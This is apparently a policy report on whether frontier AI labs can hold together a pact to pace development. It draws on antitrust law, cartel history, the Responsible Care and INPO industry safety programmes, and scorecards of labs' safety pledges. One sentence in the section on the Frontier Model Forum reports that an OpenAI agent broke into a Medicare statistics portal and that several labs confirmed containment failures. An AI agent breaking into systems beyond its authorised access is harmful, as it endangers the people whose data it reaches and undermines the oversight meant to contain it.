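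Refusing to deal with outsiders is a stronger penalty when a pact has more members. Suppose that six labs all do business with one another, that pact members refuse to deal with outsiders, and that each side loses 1 unit for every relationship broken. If five labs have joined, the outsider loses 5 and each member loses 1. If only two have joined, each outsider loses 2 and each member loses 4. Exclusion hurts each outsider more than each member only when more than half the labs have joined. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this through a minimum-participation clause, which delayed its start until countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

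Every member state of the United Nations has since ratified the Protocol, but the trade ban was not the only reason. Rich members also paid developing countries to comply, and chemical companies developed substitutes.

### What labs could keep from outsiders

Labs do not set tariffs, but they and their business partners control several things that an outsider would want.

| Benefit | What an outsider loses | Would anyone really withhold it? |
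|---|---|---|
| Safety research, test results and incident reports | Knowledge that makes its models safer | Probably not, because its accidents endanger the members too |
| Pooled computing power | Larger and cheaper safety tests | Yes, because chips are scarce |
| Chips and cloud services | The means to train large models | Only if the sellers give up a customer |
| Approval from customers and insurers | Sales and cheaper cover | Yes, if they fear losses of their own |
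| Joint testing and standards work | Reputation and a say in the rules | Yes, because refusing costs little |

Safety research is the most natural thing for a safety pact to share, but probably the worst thing to withhold as a penalty. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the members' methods would cut it to 5%. Keeping those methods secret would leave the members facing an extra five percentage points of risk. The outsider knows they would do better to share the research, so the threat to withhold it is not credible, and a threat to punish a cheater by racing has the same weakness.

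*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that shared access to computing power would keep labs from neglecting safety because they lack resources. This would appeal to a lab that was short of chips, but not to Google, which makes its own. It could also weaken the pact, because a lab that spends 10% of its computing power on safety could get half of that from the shared pool and move 5% of its own into making its models more capable.

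Customers and insurers can reward members without any agreement among labs. A bank might buy only from developers whose models an outside auditor has checked, and an insurer might charge unaudited developers more. Official pressure pushes in the same direction. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department expects companies to have rigorous internal controls that quickly detect problems with their AI. But customers and insurers care mainly about failures that would hurt them. They would reward a reliable model, which a lab could build while developing as fast as possible.

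Joint work is a smaller reward. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and Business Today cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on an industry standards body. Losing a place in such projects would embarrass a lab but do it little other harm. The penalty would be larger if customers insisted on the body's approval, but then a few leading labs would control who could sell.

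Labs may also be able to stop outsiders from copying them. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from replicating their work. If half of an outsider's progress came from copying and it could not replace that half, a successful block would cut it to half speed. Pact members could then also slow to half speed and keep their lead. Blocking copying is one of the few penalties that labs already have a commercial reason to impose.

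### Sharing technology with a rival that holds back

A leader could also persuade a specific rival to stop racing by giving it something in return. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager model two states that build up knowledge over time. Each advance brings some benefit, but a new technology may harm both states when either first deploys it. The first state to reach "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In the bargain Stafford and Trager study, the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries.

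Paying the laggard in cash would not work. Suppose a laggard is four months behind and could no longer threaten the leader if it fell 12 months behind. If it stopped racing in return for regular payments, the leader would have no reason to keep paying after eight months. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the agreement.

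Whether such a deal is possible depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If ordinary advances are valuable and the prize for coming first is also large, a deal requires the laggard to be close enough to force the leader to make one. If the prize is large enough, a deal is possible only when the gap is neither too large nor too small.

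Stafford and Trager find that these bargains can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because a leader that hides its discoveries cannot turn them into products. Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons but only nine have, which Stafford and Trager attribute partly to this help and partly to military alliances. Critics say that civilian assistance spread weapons technology.

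That criticism points to the bargain's assumption that the leader can share useful technology without sharing the dangerous kind. Nuclear reactors and bombs share some technology, but treaty drafters can at least distinguish between them. A general-purpose AI model that writes good software may also be good at hacking, and better training methods improve both skills. The bargain is more plausible for sharing finished applications, or supervised access to the leader's model, than for sharing research.

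### A broker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an independent broker that would arrange for labs to share computing power, data and some design ideas. Because these deals would speed the labs up, the broker would charge a fee equal to the extra damage it expects from the acceleration (a Pigouvian tax) and spend the money on alignment research.

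The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which labs may launch a system even though they expect a loss. Suppose a launch costs 1, a disaster costs every lab 10, the lab that comes second gets 25% of the market, and a launched system has an 80% chance of being safe. When the market is worth 4, the lab that launches first expects to lose 0.6 and the other expects to lose 1.2, so each would rather be first. With these numbers, labs rush to launch once the market is worth 2.5, although the first to launch expects a loss until it is worth 5. Tan calls this range the "Suicide Region".

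The broker's fund is meant to close this range by making launches safer. In the example, the chance of a safe launch would have to rise from 80% to 95%. Suppose alignment research at its current rate would take six years to raise that chance from zero to 95%. A fund that increased the rate by its original amount every year would shorten that to about 2.6 years. Dividing the market more evenly would also work, because the range disappears at 80% safety if the lab in second place gets 40% of the market. However, sharing the market this way would largely end competition between the labs.

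Two labs that met through the broker could later deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes that the broker exclude them from future deals. If each deal is worth 10 to a lab before a fee of 4, the lab saves 4 once by going around the broker and then loses 6 in every later round. It stays with the broker if its discount factor is above 0.4. This probably overstates the deterrent, because the two labs could keep cooperating with each other after the broker excludes them.

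The fund depends on alignment research that does not also make models more capable. If half its money went into capabilities by accident, reaching 95% would take about 3.3 years instead of 2.6, and the market would sooner reach the point at which labs rush to launch. Kapelko shows that a larger broker does not solve this problem. The fee also depends on the size of the expected damage, which labs dispute. A lab that thinks the danger is small would consider the fee too high, yet a pact would most need to attract that lab.

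### A penalty that labs accept in advance

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to act safely and only signatories who break it are penalized. An authority that punished all risky development would also stop projects that are risky but worthwhile. The paper models developers who tend to imitate whichever strategy has been most successful. It finds that the arrangement leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race that it examines, whether other developers or an institution impose the penalty.

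In the earlier monthly example, a lab that cheats for four months gains about 24, so a fine larger than that would deter it. The model assumes someone can detect the breach and collect the fine. Kapelko objects that models of this kind rely on a regulator without explaining who would pay for one or give it authority. Stafford and Trager criticise an earlier model by Han and colleagues for using a form of natural selection to weed out unsafe developers instead of modelling their strategic choices. This omission matters when there are only a few labs and each plans several moves ahead.

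The penalty also does not affect a lab that refuses to sign. It could strengthen a pact that already has the right members, but something else would have to get them to join.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Cutting off an outsider's computing power would be much more forceful than any of these measures. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, argues that a coalition of governments could do this without every country joining. Its proposed agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence in member states and stop exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them to non-members.

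The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider could not realistically build its own supply. Without China, the plan would be much weaker, because China is slowly trying to reproduce each step of the chain.

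The coalition would also use rewards and penalties like those of a climate club. Members would get access to shared, supervised computing power, and poorer countries would get technical help. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, whose providers could otherwise undercut companies that bear the cost of safety rules. They would also forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research anywhere. A country that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

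An outsider's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. If it lost a fifth of them each year, it would have about 40% left after four years. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, the remaining chips could by then do more than six times as much as the full set could at the start. The MIRI team accepts that algorithmic progress might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take many years for a country with few chips. The agreement therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

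Labs could not do this themselves. They don't control the factories, and Nvidia profits from selling to their competitors. They also can't ban imports, arrest researchers who move abroad or seize hardware, which the proposal allows as a last resort. Google could refuse to rent its chips to an outsider, but the outsider could rent from another cloud provider.

Once governments take over enforcement, labs comply because the law requires it. The agreement among governments must then be self-enforcing, because no authority stands above them. Each government would have to prefer staying in the coalition to racing, and the two whose membership matters most, the United States and China, also have the most to gain from leading in AI.

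### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law limits how far labs can go without government involvement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them.

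A joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as a restriction on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to four conditional pause designs proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Design | What makes labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
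| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all labs to pause when one model fails | Medium, since the contracts together still work like a joint restriction |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | High, with a real chance of per se illegality |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for obeying it |

The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold would also prove that an agreement existed. A published schedule of penalties would make it harder for labs to forgive a cheater, but it would also be especially useful to a prosecutor.

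A court might still apply the rule of reason. Felstead notes in the longer paper that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience with, or in industries that need some cooperation to exist. Even then, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, given the scale of the risk to people outside the industry, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

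Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Their statement covered technical information such as threat signatures, not prices, costs or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI incidents and model vulnerabilities. It treats discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as much closer to breaking antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

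Joint punishment of an outsider carries more antitrust risk than sharing information because its purpose is to weaken a competitor. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal even though its aim was to stop copying. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a buyers' cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal, but said it might be if the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The leading labs and their cloud partners could easily meet that description.

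The legally safest benefits are therefore those that members would hardly miss, so they do little to hold a pact together. Sharing technology also carries legal risk. A leading American lab that gave a rival technology in return for the rival staying out of some area of development could be charged with market allocation, a classic per se offence. Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids this problem because it is between states.

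### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver and compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

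Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, while Amodei was also asking to discuss limits on speed. Existing law probably allows most cooperation on safety. The main legal risk is in discussing limits on speed, which a pacing pact requires.

On September 18, four consumers filed an antitrust class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. It contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Public endorsement is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the case may fail, but it gives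 labs that want to reassure one another in public a reason to say less.

Even a small legal cost weakens a pact. If the risk of antitrust damages, which US courts triple, costs each lab 1 a month while it complies, its payoff in the earlier example falls from 10 to 9. With a four-month delay, the discount factor it needs to keep complying rises from 0.84 to 0.87.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for such a waiver and compared them to "moat digging", meaning they would protect the big labs from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance and that any frontier lab that asked for a meeting would get one, though none had asked.

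Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal their work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had tried to include a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Banks–Schiff proposal would help with disclosure, but the topics it lists do not include a joint limit on speed.

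Most of the antitrust specialists questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, so their answers are only a rough guide to expert opinion. The Justice Department's memo of December 3 covers how companies control their own use of AI, and in it the department declines to act as a "general regulator" of the technology.

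Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would apply the law to a specific plan they submit. A favourable letter might persuade a judge, but it would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. The consumers in *Buist* sued six days after Amodei published his essay.

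## What do cartels and earlier industry safety pacts show?

For well over a century, firms have made promises that no court will enforce. Most of the evidence about such promises comes from price-fixing, but chemical companies and nuclear operators have also promised one another to operate more safely.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across studies, and the typical cartel lasted five or six years. About half ended within five years, but between 12% and 37% lasted more than ten years. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted a single year and about twice as many lasted four to six years. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its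 first breakdown.

A pact to pace the next one or two generations of models might need to last only two or three years, and most of the recorded cartels lasted that long. The main worry is therefore that a pact would collapse within a year, as some of the cartels did.

International cartels between the world wars are a particularly close comparison. They were legal in most countries, so firms could meet openly and write down penalties, but they could not rely on anyone else to enforce the terms. In a sample of such cartels from 1920 to 1939, the 28 that ended before the Second World War lasted 3.7 years on average. The average for the whole sample, including cartels still running when war came, was 8.3 years.

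These records probably exaggerate how often collusion works, because cartels that collapse in their first months leave little evidence. Suppose 60 of every 100 cartels collapse after three months and 40 last eight years, for an average of about 3.4 years. If each year of operation brings a 10% chance of leaving evidence that prosecutors later find, the cartels they find will have lasted 7.5 years on average. Other biases work in the opposite direction, since prosecution cuts some cartels short and those with quarrelling members may be easier to catch. Levenstein and Suslow concede that nobody knows whether the cartels that prosecutors catch resemble the ones that escape.

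An agreement's long life is also weak evidence of its success. A British government survey found that members had carried out some agreements only in part, or not at all. AI developers could likewise renew a safety pact every year without slowing down.

### What ended them

Since George Stigler's work in the 1960s, many economists have seen secret cheating as the greatest threat to a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow compiled the causes of cartel collapse from earlier datasets by Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow, and from case studies of 19 industries.

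| Cause of collapse | Eckbo (23 cartels) | Griffin (54) | Suslow (71) | Case studies (50 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disagreement among members | 43% | 33% | 24% | Bargaining problems about 25%, cheating under 10% |
| New entrants or substitute products | 26% | 33% | 15% | Just over a third |
| Wars and other outside shocks | 30% | 50% | 42% | 15% |
| Prosecution | – | Counted as a shock | 18% | Just over 10% |

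Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because he gave some cartels more than one cause. Of the sources here, only the case studies separate cheating from open disagreement, and in them cheating ended just three episodes.

Cheating can still harm a cartel despite this low figure. Historians mostly study successful cartels, which had usually invested heavily in preventing cheating. One historian of nineteenth-century American railroads argued that their cartels failed because they could not stop members from cheating. The low figure suggests that a group can control cheating if it invests in good monitoring, after which other problems become more important.

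New entrants can break up a cartel. American salt producers, who formed the country's first known price-fixing cartel, tried repeatedly to collude in the nineteenth century. Each attempt collapsed within a year or two because newcomers could easily start producing salt. In a study of American export cartels, a cartel in its tenth year was 28% to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Levenstein and Suslow think this is because outsiders have had longer to respond to the high price. This fits the earlier argument that new companies threaten a five-year safety pact much more than a one-year pact.

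Bargaining problems, which arise when conditions change and members cannot agree on new terms, affected almost every cartel in the case studies. Labs would probably face them sooner than most industries, because a limit on computing power becomes less strict as algorithms improve, and each lab would want a different replacement. Technological change was decisive in ending four of the cartels Griffin studied, in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. A British study found collusion most common in industries with moderate growth, perhaps because very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new competitors.

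A member's finances matter too. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that market interest rates had no significant effect on how long more recent international cartels lasted, but that changes in individual firms' discount rates did. They later described the cause as financial weakness, which can make a firm less patient. This supports the earlier suggestion that a lab running out of money would be a pact's weakest member.

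### How members watched and punished one another

Successful cartels relied more on monitoring their members than on price wars. Seven of the 19 industries used a joint sales agency, which sold every member's output, so no member could secretly undercut the rest. Other cartels sent their figures to a third party. The European cartonboard producers, for example, reported their orders, output and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that gave them back only the totals.

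The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 combined monitoring with compensation. Senior executives agreed the broad terms, and more junior managers exchanged monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota. This took away much of the gain from overselling without a price war.

Labs could copy this with computing power. A lab that exceeded its limit on research compute by a tenth could donate the same amount of compute to shared safety tests the next quarter. But unlike the citric acid company, which had gained only sales and could hand them back, the lab would keep whatever it had discovered with the extra compute.

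Levenstein and Suslow's 2011 study found that cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. The retaliation may not have caused the break-ups, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish.

Zhou tried to get around a similar difficulty in a study of 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. In the raw data, cartels that exchanged information and made transfers based on it did not last significantly longer. Zhou then used differences in the firms' languages to isolate the effect of these schemes, assuming that language affects a cartel's survival only through its choice of scheme. The corrected results are consistent with the theory that such schemes prolong cartels. This assumption may not hold, because firms that share a language may also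 trust one another more.

### The sugar refiners

The best record of how members policed an agreement comes from the Sugar Institute, a trade association through which American refiners colluded from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) is based on detailed notes of the institute's weekly meetings.

The Institute's Code of Ethics made refiners sell on the same terms so that price cuts would be easy to see, but the Institute did not fix prices or output. Free storage, for example, lowers a refiner's real price without changing its listed one, but it is easy to notice when every other refiner sells on the same terms.

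Refiners also used the meetings to interpret and adapt the rules, and to explain decisions that rivals might otherwise mistake for cheating. Members kept finding new ways to cheat, and the Institute wrote new rules in response. It also acted as a court where an accused refiner could dispute the facts or argue that its conduct made sense for an honest firm. When a refiner had broken the rules, the others usually ignored it or did the same. Outside the South, they did not start a price war.

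Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* points out that the Institute had less power over its members than a head office has over its divisions. A head office can demand records and audit them. Employees of an evaluator such as METR, who already work inside a lab, may be better placed to do this than the Institute was.

Two of its practices would suit a safety pact. The first is a common definition of whatever the pact limits. If labs counted research compute in the same way, they would find it harder to disguise research as customer service. The second is a hearing before members respond to a suspected violation, which would filter out false alarms.

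The mild punishments are harder for AI labs to copy. When a refiner cut its price and the others followed, they all lost some profit until prices recovered. If labs matched one another's breaches, each round would leave safety work further behind the frontier, and nobody could undo that later.

### A safety code without sanctions

Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989, is a better test than cartels of what firms do when they promise safety, because cartel members restrain themselves for money. Public trust in the chemical industry had fallen sharply after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. Nash, who studied such programmes, observes that trade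 associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes for cutting waste but set no targets for how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year with no required outside check, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

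King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tracked 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 to test whether Responsible Care worked. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals by danger, so that a pound of the most hazardous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They scored each plant by the gap between its emissions and what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit that year. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved, controlling for differences such as company size and, in one version, for any fixed difference between companies.

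King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved faster than outsiders, and weak evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox had predicted this, because membership could reassure regulators, courts and the public without requiring much change.

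The study measures routine emissions, so it would miss any improvements Responsible Care made elsewhere, such as in emergency planning. Comparing members with non-members would also understate the benefit if members taught their suppliers and customers to pollute less. But the programme's supporters had expected peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how to improve its members, and the study found no sign that they did.

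Public data on emissions did not make up for the lack of sanctions. The government published each plant's emissions but not the plant's output, so a reader could not easily tell whether high emissions came from dirty production or high output. King and Lenox had to match plants with employee records from a business directory to compare them. Rivals that know only a lab's total computing power have the same problem.

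The association later changed the programme. Replying to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes usually have pressure from activists or a threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. When he and Lenox studied Responsible Care, it had many meetings and some outside pressure, but no impartial checks.

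A trade association can expel members that break its rules. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, and their results suggest that a credible threat of expulsion discourages the worst polluters from joining. Four programmes are too few to be sure of this, and expulsion deters only labs that value the benefits of membership.

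### The nuclear operators

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect and rate each plant. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*, comes from the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

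INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but its members have several reasons to listen to it. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, so a poor rating is embarrassing. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account. Federal law also makes every operator contribute to the damages if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

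King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down. INPO did not need to punish members itself as long as they believed it might pass its findings to the commission.

Operators also had little reason to hide good ideas from each other or welcome each other's problems. In INPO's early years, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so an operator did not lose customers to another by spending on safety.

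INPO is widely considered a success, but the evidence for this is less rigorous than King and Lenox's. Every American operator joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. The regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators had their own reasons to improve, since a plant earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown. These factors probably explain some of the improvement credited to INPO.

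### Which of these do frontier labs resemble?

| | Price cartels | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Usually fewer than ten in US cases | 130 of about 1,500 | Every US operator | Six in the White House Accord, with capable labs outside |
| How others learn of a breach | Sales reports, audits, market prices | Emissions data that are hard to interpret | Inspectors inside the plant | Evaluators inside two labs, who do not check speed |
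| Effect of another firm's accident | No equivalent | Damages the whole industry's reputation | Threatens every plant | Could bring regulation or catastrophe for all, or new customers for rivals |
| Rivalry | Same customers | Often the same customers | Mostly separate territories | Same customers, and perhaps a lasting lead |

The small number of frontier labs favours a pact. Most American cartels had fewer than ten members, and the international cartels of the 1990s with more than about half a dozen relied on a trade association or a government to organise them. Contrary to theory, larger cartels did not necessarily fail sooner. In one American study, 64% of the cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of the smaller ones. Trade associations may explain part of the difference. Adding a few labs to a pact might therefore do little harm if a competent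 body ran it.

The labs are currently closer to Responsible Care than to INPO in how visible breaches are, because outsiders can see plenty of information but cannot easily tell from it who is keeping a promise.

It is less clear how an accident at one lab would affect the others. Suppose each rival loses 5 from new restrictions and gains 3 from customers who leave the careless lab. Each rival is 2 worse off, so it has a reason to help that lab avoid accidents. If each gained 8 from customers instead, it would be 3 better off and would not have that reason to help. For nuclear operators, the gain in customers was close to zero. For labs, it could be large after a modest accident, because customers know the companies by name and can switch quickly. After a catastrophe, there might be no customers left to gain. Labs therefore have a shared interest in preventing accidents mainly in the worst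 cases, and a pact that relied on that interest would be weakest at preventing ordinary accidents.

Labs could strengthen the connection by setting up a mutual insurer. Each lab would pay part of the cost of the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to inspect the other labs. This might be easier to agree on than a limit on development speed, and it would not require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. However, it would cover only losses that an insurer could pay.

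The labs differ most from the nuclear operators in how much they compete with one another. A lab that holds back can lose customers and a lead that it may never recover, a problem INPO did not face in its early years. Many American plants have sold power in competitive wholesale markets since the late 1990s, and INPO has survived, but by then it had the backing of insurers and a regulator, and its members had cooperated for two decades. Competing plants also sell the same product, so an operator whose costs were higher than its rivals' for a year could catch up later.

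## How have AI developers' own commitments held up?

AI companies have signed safety pledges since 2023. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they have mostly judged their own progress.

| Pact | Who signed | Main promises | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect model weights, report capabilities and limits | Nobody | None |
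| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if a model's risks exceed a set threshold | Nobody | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members see only what others send | None announced |
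| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | None |

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding on paper. The signatories, which included Samsung and Naver of South Korea and Zhipu of China, each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides how strict its commitment is.

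Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that several leading labs founded in 2023, exchange information in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much they share. The public has sometimes learned of incidents late. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed containment failures in September 2026. That month, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had told the other Forum members before then.

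### What the scorecards found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the 2023 commitments into specific items and scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. The average there was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%.

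A score of zero may reflect secrecy instead of neglect, since a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its model weights. But a rival deciding whether to keep a pact knows little more than these researchers did, so a promise kept in secret gives it scarcely more reason to keep the pact than a broken one.

The Seoul signatories had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, compared with 20 signatories. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August, about three months late.

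*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. These scores cannot be compared with those for the White House commitments, because the companies never agreed to meet the 65 criteria.

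The companies generally did not specify the capability at which they would pause development, and this gap matters more than the scores. A promise to stop was the core of what they signed in Seoul, but without a stated threshold, no one can show that a company has broken it.

When a promise was specific enough to break, developers faced few consequences for breaking it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google defended its testing and reporting, and the signatories had not agreed on a procedure for settling the dispute. The Sugar Institute was better equipped to settle disputes because it held weekly hearings for accused refiners.

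Neither study can show how much the pledges changed what labs did, because labs tested their models before 2023 and some published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The Seoul deadline probably led companies without frameworks to publish them sooner, as xAI's hurried draft suggests. Publishing sooner is weaker evidence that a framework restrains the company that wrote it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

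Several labs' safety policies take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

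Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and notes that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

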